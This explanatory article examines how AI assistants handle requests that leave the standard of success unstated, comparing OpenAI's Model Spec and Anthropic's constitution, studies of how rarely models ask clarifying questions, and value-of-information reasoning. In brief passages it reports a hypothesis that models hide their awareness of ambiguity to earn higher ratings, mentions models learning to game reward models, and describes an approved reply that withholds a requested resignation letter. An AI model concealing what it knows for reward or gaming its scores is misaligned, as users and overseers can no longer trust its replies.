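# How an AI assistant should act when the user has not said what would count as success

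## What does it mean for a standard of success to be unstated?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for a poem, a travel plan or a logo without saying what would make it good. A standard of success is whatever the user would judge the result by, whether or not they have stated it. A request is underspecified if it leaves out that standard, or some other detail that would change which answer is best. The assistant then has to decide what to do, which is hardest in creative and open-ended work, where nobody can look up the right answer.

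OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a typical case in which a user writes, "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband". The user gives the occasion and the reader, but not the tone, the length or what the couple finds funny.

The assistant can ask clarifying questions before or during the work to learn what the user wants, such as "Should it be romantic, funny or a bit of both?" or "Is there a memory you would like in it?"

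It can show an option set, which is two or more different drafts, directions or sketches for the user to choose from or react to:

- "I still listen for your key in the door."
- "You snore like a tractor and I would marry you again tomorrow."
- "Thank you for the ordinary days. I like those best."

The assistant can instead commit, which means choosing one reading of the request and doing the work on that basis. For a Valentine's card, it might write: "Happy Valentine's Day, my love. Coming home to you is still the best part of the day. Thank you for making me laugh when I am determined not to, and for leaving me the last of the coffee. I would choose you again." If the assistant adds that it kept the card warm rather than funny and can change that, it has made a stated assumption, a choice on the user's behalf that the user can see and correct.

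Research on underspecified requests often leaves out replies that offer several versions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web and write reports, sorts replies into three groups: agents that answered without noticing the gap, agents that noticed it and stated an assumption, and agents that asked. None of the groups covers agents that offer several versions. That may suit long research reports, which take a lot of work to write three times, but an assistant can write three opening lines for a card with almost no effort.

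### Four situations behind the same words

Suppose that four people send the assistant this same sentence about the card.

One user wants a funny card because their husband cannot stand sentiment, but they left that standard unsaid. A clarifying question seems natural, since they could answer it in three words. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and calls this kind of gap "underexpressed". The systems that address it mostly propose an interpretation for the user to correct, or ask questions that narrow the possibilities. A finished card with a stated assumption might do nearly as well as a question, because a user with a settled standard can say at once what is wrong with the card.

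Another user would know the right card on sight but cannot describe it. Asked about tone, they answer, "I don't know, something that sounds like us." Their standard is tacit. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". One of their examples is a parent who knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot spell out the criteria for a sensing system called Gensors, which accepts example images instead. Ram and colleagues class this parent as underexpressed too, because an answer exists and the system has to recover it. The difference matters for an assistant because asking about tone helps a user who forgot to mention it, but not one who cannot put it into words. Offering a set of options seems the better reply to a tacit standard, since recognising a good card is easier than specifying one. However, the right answer has to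 be among the options, a weakness that Ram and colleagues point out for any closed set of choices.

A user may also have a preference they cannot state because they have not yet worked it out. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), which presents a method for training assistants to help in such cases, describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, and the user feels it is wrong without knowing why. They suggest it may need "a unique tone", but cannot say what kind when the assistant asks. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down revision is too distant. The user takes several turns to discover that they want a narrative that holds its emotion back but still reveals something personal. An open question fails in such a case because, as the paper puts it, "there is nothing to surface".

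Drafts that differ from one another look more promising when the user hasn't yet formed a preference, since the user learns something from each one they reject. A question that lists concrete options, such as "Romantic, funny or a bit of both?", can also help, and it doesn't require any drafts.

Tacit standards and unformed preferences are hard to tell apart in practice, because users with either one say "I'm not sure" and react to drafts. The difference should show when the drafts change. A user with a tacit standard ought to prefer the same draft whichever others are shown with it, while a user with an unformed preference may choose differently depending on the other drafts. Ram and colleagues say that when a system generates candidates for the user to select from, a different set would have led the user to want something else. An assistant offering options to a user with an unformed preference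 therefore has a responsibility that it doesn't have with someone who already holds a standard, because it helps shape what the user ends up wanting.

Finally, a user may have no preference. The card goes in the post in ten minutes and any decent one will do. Ram and colleagues call this gap "underconstrained", meaning that any reasonable choice satisfies the request. The systems they reviewed often fill in a default and let the user edit it. Sonora, a tool for building three-dimensional soundscapes, does this with the volume and position of a requested sound. Choosing without asking seems right here, since a question would only slow the user down. But the category covers both details that the user left open on purpose and details they never considered, and someone who never thought about length may still dislike a two-page card.

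The four situations describe parts of a request better than they describe users. The same user can know that the card must be funny, have no idea yet how it should end, and not care whether it rhymes.

The wording of a request gives little help in telling the situations apart, a problem librarians have long faced. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) draws on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four levels of need. The first is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words. The second is an ill-defined area of doubt that they can ramble about, the third is a clear statement of the question, and the fourth is the question recast to fit what the library's files can deliver. Taylor observed that people who do not know the librarian well tend to start with the recast question, stated confidently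 and precisely, and that the librarian's skill lies in working back from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a card" may likewise have reduced a vaguer wish to what they expect a chatbot to manage, so a confident request is poor evidence that the user has settled on what they want.

The pairings of situation and reply are still conjectures. Ram and colleagues found a matching pattern across their 198 systems: designers tend to generate candidates for undecided users, supply defaults or adjustable settings where details are open, and confirm or correct where the user has a fixed target. But this is evidence about designers, because the reviewers coded what each design presupposes about its users. They could not tell from a paper's description of a system what those users had in mind, and they did not test whether the pairings produce better results. They also found systems of every kind that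 show something first and wait for a reaction, even where the user's wish was already well formed, which they attribute partly to how easy it has become to generate candidates. OpenAI prefers that the assistant respond to the Valentine's card request with a question and marks a generic finished card as a violation, though it does not know which of the four users is writing.

### Missing facts and missing standards

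Two other requests in the *Model Spec* are ambiguous about a fact or reference, unlike the request for a card. One user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, which could be the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. Another asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name shared by a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York and a baseball team in Japan. Each user means one particular city or team and can name it in a word, after which anyone can check the answer. The user who wants a card may have no particular card in mind and may be unable to describe one they would like. Even if they say it should be "funny", many cards would fit that description, some good and some bad.

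Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, offer a taxonomy of underspecified queries that covers both kinds of gap. Their four types are:

| What the query leaves open | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary component | "What's the capital?", with no country |
| A word or reference | Which "Giants" went to the playoffs |
| A perspective or level of detail | Whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily |
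| A standard or preference | The "best" smartwatches of 2023 |

The Valentine's card belongs mainly in the bottom row. Huang and colleagues note that queries of this type can have many readings, even infinitely many, but they still define the problem as working out which reading the user intended. That definition suits their aim of explaining why language models fail on standard question-answering tests. They used a language model to flag underspecified questions in four such tests, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of them. These shares are rough because the model's labels matched expert labels only 77% of the time. Another model, given the correct answers, then rewrote the flagged questions to make them fully specified. On one test, Natural Questions, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on the flagged questions.

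The taxonomy has two limits for creative work. The repair works back from a correct answer, and there is no correct Valentine's card. The types also classify sentences, so they can't distinguish the four users above, who all sent the same one. A classifier could correctly label all four requests "undetermined standard or preference", but the assistant couldn't determine from that label whether to ask, offer or commit.

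The same limit applies to the best measurements of how much underspecification hurts performance. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions about photographs from Korean online communities and wrote an explicit version of each. The explicit versions raised the scores of the six models they compared by about 8 to 22 points; GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%. GPT-5 with web search still did worse on the original questions than GPT-5 without search did on the explicit ones. However, Choi and colleagues filtered out overly subjective or unverifiable questions early in the selection. Their result is good evidence that missing facts lower scores, but it doesn't estimate the effect of missing standards. There is no obvious way to measure that effect by the same method, because the scores depend on a checklist of what a correct answer contains.

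Many creative requests leave out both the standard for success and the facts needed to meet it. To write a card that could only be for the user's husband, the assistant needs his name, a shared memory, and confirmation of details such as whether he snores. OpenAI's recommended reply asks about both tone and memories. Drafts can help a user find the tone but can't supply the memory, so even a user with no preference about tone may need to answer a question or fill in a blank.

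### How an assistant learns what to do

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further, which is called post-training. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on post-training, Verma (2026) sums up the three main post-training methods as teaching form, taste and judgment.

In training, the model learns what form its replies should take by imitating good replies to example requests. If every request for a card in the examples is paired with a finished card, the model will tend to reply with a finished card too.

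Developers learn about taste by having people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They often use these picks to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that developers have to learn preferences from human judgments because preferences are subjective. The trained reward model can then score new answers without a person judging them.

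In Verma's scheme, judgment comes from a verifier, which automatically marks an answer right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the two standard cases: matching the final answer in mathematics and running the program in coding. It also notes that using a verifier instead of a reward model removes a component that the model in training could learn to game. For a Valentine's card, a verifier can count the words or check for the husband's name, but it cannot check whether the card is any good.

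In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, a reward model or a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) states the aim for a verifier, and it takes the same form for a reward model. The assistant receives a request *x* and writes an answer *y*, the answer gets a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the assistant to make the average score as high as possible. The score depends on the request and the answer, and the four users sent the same request. Unless the assistant has other information about them, a funny card earns the same score for the user who wanted a joke as for the user who would have hated one.

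The assistant can get around this by asking a question or offering a set of options, because the user's reaction becomes part of the conversation and can inform the next answer. But the benefit comes only in that next turn. Kim and colleagues point out that common training methods reward complete answers in a single turn, as if the first message contained every important detail. Such methods treat a clarifying question as a failure to answer.

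Many developers score an assistant on whole conversations with a simulated user, because real people are slow and expensive. The simulated user is a language model, often given a hidden goal. Kim and colleagues build theirs from finished works such as stories and drawings. A language model lists the requirements that a work satisfies, makes them gradually vaguer, and arranges them in a tree, so that "includes an animal" branches into "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". The simulated user starts with only the vague requirements and can mention a more specific one only after discovering it. It discovers one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows a draft that satisfies it, and sometimes after a series of near misses. The assistant gets a point for each discovery and a penalty for long replies. Developers can use the scores to choose good conversations for imitation, to rank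 pairs of replies, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

This arrangement gives the training program a complete record of the user's unstated standard, which it never has with a real user. It also fixes that standard before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of preferences rather than their construction, because the assistant can reveal only what the simulated user was already disposed to like, and those preferences never change. In that respect, the simulated user is more like the person who would know the right card on sight than the person whose preference forms while reading the drafts.

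## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and both documents cover requests that leave something out. In 2024, OpenAI's advice on such requests was one line, "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", in the list of defaults in *Introducing the Model Spec*. By October 2025, it had become a full guideline with worked examples.

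Under that guideline, the assistant weighs the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. OpenAI warns that trivial questions can waste the user's time and that stating an assumption may work better. A reply can combine a question, an assumption, an informed guess and a suggestion of what information would improve the answer. This list does not include showing several drafts.

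A "guideline" is the weakest of the Spec's five levels of instruction, and context alone can override it. A user who has said "just write something" three times in the conversation has probably overridden any advice to ask about the card.

### OpenAI's worked examples

OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to a request for a Valentine's card with questions. It rejects a finished card that opens with "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" and calls the husband's love a guiding light, explaining that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation".

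The advice is the reverse when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking which Rochester they mean is a violation, even though the user could answer in one word.

For the Giants roster, OpenAI approves a question that names the three teams. It also approves giving the San Francisco roster right away if the assistant's memory of earlier conversations shows that the user is a San Francisco fan. Without that memory, OpenAI treats the same reply as a violation. It may object to the lack of a caveat as much as to the guess, which would explain why it accepts a guess with no context in the Rochester example. There, the assistant tells the user that it might have the wrong city, whereas the rejected Giants reply, as OpenAI prints it, opens with the San Francisco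 roster and doesn't mention the other teams.

In the fourth example, a developer wants a short Python function translated into JavaScript and tells the assistant to output only valid code. The function reads a file, which JavaScript does differently depending on where it runs, and the developer hasn't said where that will be. OpenAI rejects the question "What runtime environment will the code be executed in?" The approved reply is written for one environment, Node.js, with a comment at the top of the code to note this. This makes sense if a program will read the reply, because a program can run code with a comment in it but can't answer a question.

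The Spec's section on flattery also has an example in which the assistant asks a question after doing the work. A user shows the assistant a haiku about eating McRib fries in a hotel room at 10:30 pm. In the approved response, the assistant praises the detail, points out that the poem doesn't follow the usual syllable pattern, and ends with "Is that what you were going for?" The assistant judges the poem by a guess at the poet's standard, then checks that guess without delaying the critique.

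### Does the card fit OpenAI's own default?

The guideline's general default is that the assistant should typically "take a stab" at the request and tell the user what information would help, unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. The reply that OpenAI approves for the card contains no draft, even though the card seems to fit this default. A card in the wrong tone would take the user a few seconds to read and do no harm.

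The exception for very ambiguous tasks may explain why. Without the husband's name or a shared memory, any card will be generic, which is the problem OpenAI points out in its note. On this reading, answering a clarifying question takes the user little effort in either case, but a guess is more useful for the Rochester question than for the card. Everyone who meant Rochester, New York, can use a list of its colleges as it stands, while hardly anyone would send a generic card.

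The rejected reply also breaks the default, because it gives only the card and doesn't say what the assistant assumed or what would improve it. OpenAI adds that, when feasible, the assistant should ask its questions and start preliminary work at the same time. A two-line draft followed by "Is this the right tone, and is there a memory I could put in?" would follow every sentence of the guideline, arguably better than the approved reply does. It would also suit more of the four users who might have sent the request, including the one with ten minutes to catch the post.

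The example and the default are compatible, but only a reply that mixes drafting and asking clearly satisfies both, and OpenAI doesn't show one for the card. Someone rating a model's replies could learn from the example that the model should ask first, or from the default that it should draft first.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and a larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how models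 should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend and prefer.

The new subsection extends the idea behind the Giants example, in which memory makes the question unnecessary. Memory could also help with the card if the user has mentioned that their husband hates sentiment. It helps less when the user has not yet formed a preference, because there is nothing to remember.

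The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and judged the two philosophically and practically similar, which makes the 2025 examples a reasonable guide to OpenAI's thinking. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about hard cases. The Valentine's card example, by contrast, is a hard case, which may be why it fits poorly with the default.

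### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so replying with one word could be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

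Anthropic also wants Claude to respect "background desiderata", which are standards a reply should meet even though the user hasn't stated them and might not think to. For example, a programmer probably wants the assistant to stay in the programming language they are already using. Claude should work out these standards for itself and ask questions only when there is "genuine ambiguity".

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect the assistant to infer what it can before it asks, and neither wants a question about every gap. Anthropic also treats offering a set of options as one way of reading a request correctly, as in its example of the happy word. OpenAI's list of possible replies doesn't include this. Offering options suits small creative jobs well, because a user looking for a word can scan "cheerful, content, elated, glad" faster than they could explain which shade of happiness they mean.

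Background desiderata are close to what this reference calls an unstated standard of success, but the concept works best for standards that nearly everyone shares. For example, hardly any programmer wants Claude to switch programming languages unexpectedly. But many people want a sentimental Valentine's card and many don't, so Claude can't tell what a particular user wants from what users usually want.

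It is unclear whether the card then counts as genuine ambiguity. The many plausible tones suggest that it does, but Claude could also reason that a warm card is the most plausible reading and write one. Two careful people could disagree when grading Claude's reply against the constitution, whereas a grader using OpenAI's example would know which reply to prefer. But the precision of OpenAI's examples makes them hard to extend. They don't show what to do with a request for a wedding toast that already includes the couple's names and a story about them.

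The companies may also differ on how far an assistant should go beyond the request. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user who is sick of their job asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. In the approved reply, the assistant withholds the letter and reminds the user that they had wanted a stable income while saving for a home. OpenAI treats simply writing the letter as a violation. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and a user who asked for a letter and received career advice might think OpenAI's assistant had assumed too much.

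### How often do models ask?

Neither document describes what models do. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour and explains that it is partly a target. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI repeated the point about the October 2026 version, saying that current models do not yet fully reflect it and that the company is exploring new ways of training them to do so.

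In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They took 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people had already labeled for ambiguity. One ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

The study tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family on the questions. In one part, the models were asked to answer the questions, and another model checked whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A reply with both an answer and a clarifying question counted as both. In another part, the same ten models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

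The models' replies to ambiguous questions contained a clarifying question only 0.2% to 4.9% of the time. Yet when told to judge the same questions, most of the models called a majority of them ambiguous. Su and Cardie describe this as knowing that a question is ambiguous without showing it.

The table gives the results for six of the ten models. The third column is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

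| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

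The third column weakens the claim that the models can recognise ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called half the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Claude Sonnet distinguished them best, with a gap of about 24 points between the two rates. The labellers may have missed a second reading in some of the clear questions, but GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the rewritten questions ambiguous, and people had written those specifically to leave only one reading.

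If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked users to clarify about half of their clear questions. The models' judgments contain some information about ambiguity, but the models made almost no use of it when deciding whether to ask. This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Claude Haiku asked most often, but slightly more about clear questions than ambiguous ones, so its questions don't seem to have been a response to ambiguity.

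Su and Cardie also compared why models and people called a question ambiguous. Models too often cited a name shared by several people or things, while people more often cited scope. For example, a question about where fighting happened in the First World War could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. This may matter for creative requests, which are seldom unclear because of a shared name. A request for "a short story about my grandmother" leaves open how much of her life to cover, which is closer to the questions of scope that the models overlooked.

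Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, while Claude Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A model can learn from the passages who played Annie in each film, but not which film the user has in mind. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer the question.

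Some of the replies that contained no question may have been the right ones. Su and Cardie didn't separately count replies that stated an assumption, and they would have counted a reply that named every actress who had played Annie as a direct answer. OpenAI approves of stating an assumption in its Rochester example and allows for a comprehensive answer in its Giants example. The results also come from old models. The paper's text names Claude 3.5 models, although one of its appendix tables lists Claude 4.5 versions, and the newest OpenAI model is GPT-4.1.

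*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* covers both a newer model and stated assumptions. The study began with conversation logs from three junior researchers who had used DR Tulu, one of the agents studied, for two weeks. Whenever a report disappointed them, they rewrote the request and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request included information missing from the first. The first request had left out limits on scope in 45% of those cases, precise terms in 37%, and preferences such as criteria or format in 33%.

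The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three existing tests and gave the shortened versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. They didn't warn the agents that anything might be missing. A language model sorted the replies, and its classifications closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 192. The ranges below show the lowest and highest shares across the three tests.

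| Agent | Information removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | All three kinds | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preferences only | 0–2.1% | 8.7–36.5% | 61.5–91.3% |
| DR Tulu | All three kinds | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| DR Tulu | Preferences only | 0% | 11.1–37.9% | 62.1–88.9% |
| Tongyi | All three kinds | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
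| Tongyi | Preferences only | 0% | 3.7–13.8% | 86.2–96.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than any model in Su and Cardie's study when a request had lost all three kinds of detail. It also asked in 9.5% of cases on two of the three tests when the researchers had only replaced precise terms with vaguer ones. The agents almost never asked in the rows for preferences, which are the closest either study comes to an unstated standard of success.

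They may have been right not to. Removing preferences alone usually lowered the quality scores only slightly, while removing everything cut GPT-5.4's scores by 26% to 65%. But the scores came from rubrics, and if a rubric mostly lists what a report should cover, a report may score well even when the user wanted something else from it. Asking questions also could not raise a score, because no user was there to answer them.

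The damage was easy to overlook because citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, even though the reports matched the user's needs less closely. In one case, the full request asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents also drew their search terms less from the request and more from outside both the request and the retrieved documents, which suggests that they filled the gap with whatever their training made likely.

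In three of four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that showed no awareness of a gap in the request. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The researchers suggest that agents may notice only the larger gaps, which would mean the reports with stated assumptions came from harder requests. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

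GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released several models since, including the GPT-6.2 models listed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Newer models may ask more questions. Both studies used requests for information, so assistants could ask questions much more or less often when the user wants a poem or a card.

### Why might models ask so seldom?

The leading explanation is that training often scores each reply by itself. A question helps only by improving the answer that follows, so this scoring can miss its whole benefit.

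Suppose a user is equally likely to want a romantic card or a funny one. A rater gives 10 points to a card in the right tone, 4 to a card in the wrong tone, and 3 to a reply that only asks a question. An assistant that picks a tone at random averages 7. An assistant that asks first gets 3 for the question, then 10 for the card it writes once it knows the answer. If training scores only the first reply, guessing earns 7 and asking earns 3, so the assistant learns to guess. It might learn to ask if training scored the finished card instead, because asking would then earn 10, minus a deduction for inconveniencing the user, while guessing would still earn 7.

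The explanation depends on the question getting only 3 points. A rater who imagines how the conversation will continue could give it 9, and a rater who follows OpenAI's example of the card certainly should. So scoring single replies doesn't discourage questions unless the raters, or the reward model trained on their ratings, also give higher scores to replies that look finished. Su and Cardie make this version of the argument, proposing that models learn to produce what people rate as helpful and to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high score.

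If the same explanation holds, models should have no particular reason to avoid replies that offer several options. A single reply can include both a romantic opening and a funny one, and the rater can see that one of them is good. Neither study counted such replies.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones to some degree but almost never asked for clarification, so a lack of ability can't fully explain their behavior. Su and Cardie also cite Deng and colleagues' (2023) finding that ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous requests unless the prompt explicitly told it to. The difference between DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 fits too. DR Tulu, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train it to write reports that score well on rubrics, asked about the least detailed requests at most 1% of the time,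 while GPT-5.4, with the same tools, asked at least 12.6% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways, including size.

However, none of these studies trained the same model under both kinds of scoring, and several other explanations also fit the results. The simplest is that the models followed their instructions. Su and Cardie's prompt called for an answer, and the questions look like a quiz, in which a person would also give their best guess about Annie.

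Another possible reason models rarely ask is that they detect ambiguity so poorly. An assistant that can barely tell clear questions from ambiguous ones does better to answer than to ask whenever a question seems ambiguous. Models could also learn to answer without asking before any of their replies are scored, if nearly all the example replies they learn from are finished answers.

Developers may also want assistants to ask few questions. Under OpenAI's guideline, the assistant should attempt most requests, and OpenAI promotes GPT-5.4 in its release notes as needing "less back and forth". In ChatGPT, the model can show a plan before it begins, so that the user can change its direction while it is still working. This gives the user some of the control they would have from answering a question, without making them wait for one, so the rate of questions understates how much say the user has.

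Training the same model on whole conversations could help distinguish between these explanations, but nobody in these studies ran that experiment. If scoring single replies is the main cause, the model should ask more about ambiguous requests and reply to clear ones much as before. If the main cause is poor judgment of ambiguity, the model would start asking about clear requests as well, until its training also taught it to tell the two apart.

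## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Almost every request leaves something open, so even an assistant that recognised ambiguity perfectly would have to choose which gaps to ask about. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the answer about the table is probably more useful.

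Decision theorists call this worth the value of information. It is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. "Expected" means an average over the possibilities that gives more weight to the likelier ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI assistants with a formula that amounts to this:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) × *V*(*b* | *y*) − *V*(*b*)

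- *q* is the question, such as one about the tone of a Valentine's card.
- *y* is an answer the user might give, and *p*(*y* | *q*) is the probability of that answer. The Σ means adding up over all the possible answers.
- *b* is what the assistant believes: a list of things the user might want, with a probability for each.
- *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best reply the assistant can give with those beliefs. To find it, the assistant scores each possible reply against each thing the user might want, averages the scores using the probabilities in *b*, and takes the highest average.
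- *V*(*b* | *y*) is the same quantity after the answer *y* has changed the assistant's beliefs.

The assistant should ask a question if its value outweighs the time and effort it takes the user. Leaving aside that time and effort, the value is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and write what it would have written anyway. The value is zero if every answer would lead to the same reply. An assistant that would write the same card whether the husband is 40 or 60 has no reason to ask his age, no matter how unsure of it the assistant is.

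### From calendars to sequences of questions

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. One is that a system unsure of the user's intentions should ask, but should consider how much a needless question would bother them. The paper's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

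If the user wants an appointment, it is better for LookOut to fill it in straight away than to ask first. If they don't, a question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment. LookOut should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is low, ask when it is in a middle range, and act without asking when it is high. The thresholds between these ranges depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then be surer before it acts.

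Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain system offer a partial result instead of asking a question or making a full guess. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Similarly, an assistant could write most of a card and leave a marked space for a shared memory.

LookOut only had to infer whether the user had one particular goal. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) deals with users who might want many different things to different degrees. In its model, the system has beliefs about the user's utility function, which gives a value to every possible outcome, and each question has a cost that can include the mental effort of answering.

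Earlier researchers had chosen each question as if it were the last. Boutilier pointed out that this can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant would put a couple's private joke in a card only if it knew the joke and knew that the husband would not mind seeing it written down. Neither answer alone would change the card, so each question judged alone has a value of zero, even if the two answers together would lead to the best card.

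Boutilier's remedy was to plan the whole sequence of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when something important is hidden. Here, the user's utility function is hidden, and each step is either another question or the final decision. Exact solutions are impractical, and the methods that Dong and colleagues and others built for language models in 2026 again plan only one question ahead.

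### Three replies to the request for a card

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants a sincere card, a 30% chance they want a funny one, and a 20% chance they want a mixture. A card in the right tone is worth 1, and one in the wrong tone is worth 0.2. These numbers and the costs below are made up for illustration.

If the assistant acts without asking, its best choice is the sincere card, with an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

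When the assistant asks about the tone, the question lowers the value to the user by 0.15. Let *a* be the probability that the user can answer. A user who can answer gets the right card, worth 1, and a user who can't gets the sincere card, worth 0.60 on average. Asking is therefore worth *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 0.60 − 0.15, which simplifies to 0.45 + 0.4*a*.

If the assistant offers several drafts, having to read each draft after the first lowers the value to the user by 0.1. A sincere draft and a funny one together are worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.74. Three drafts always include the right tone, so they are worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.80.

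Asking beats committing only if *a* is above 0.375, and it beats writing three drafts only if *a* is above 0.875. Even if every user could answer, asking would beat writing three drafts by only 0.05.

The best reply therefore depends on which of the four users from the first section sent the request. A user who forgot to mention the tone can almost certainly answer, so asking is best by a small margin. A user who would recognize the right card but can't describe it has an *a* close to zero, so asking is worth about 0.45, the worst of the replies, while three drafts are still worth 0.80. For a user with no preference, any card is worth 1, and asking a question only subtracts 0.15. The calculation doesn't work for a user who hasn't formed a preference yet, because it assumes that one of the three tones is already right.

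Higher stakes also make asking more worthwhile. If the cards were worth ten times as much and the penalty for taking the user's time stayed the same, asking would beat committing if the user had even a 4% chance of being able to answer. Dong and colleagues saw this effect when a model used their formula in two guessing games. A correct guess earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 points for diagnosing a disease, and each question subtracted 0.05 points in both games. The model kept asking questions for longer when diagnosing the disease.

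A narrower question about the card is worth less than an open question about tone. If the assistant asks "Should it be sincere?" and the user says no, the assistant still has to guess between funny and mixed. Before subtracting the burden of asking, that question and "Should it be funny?" are each worth 0.24, compared with 0.40 for an open question that the user can answer.

Some methods choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *CLAIM* (2026), a paper on building training examples, favours the question that most reduces the spread of models' answers. Such a rule would prefer "Should it be sincere?" because the answer splits the possibilities in half, even though the resulting cards are no better on average.

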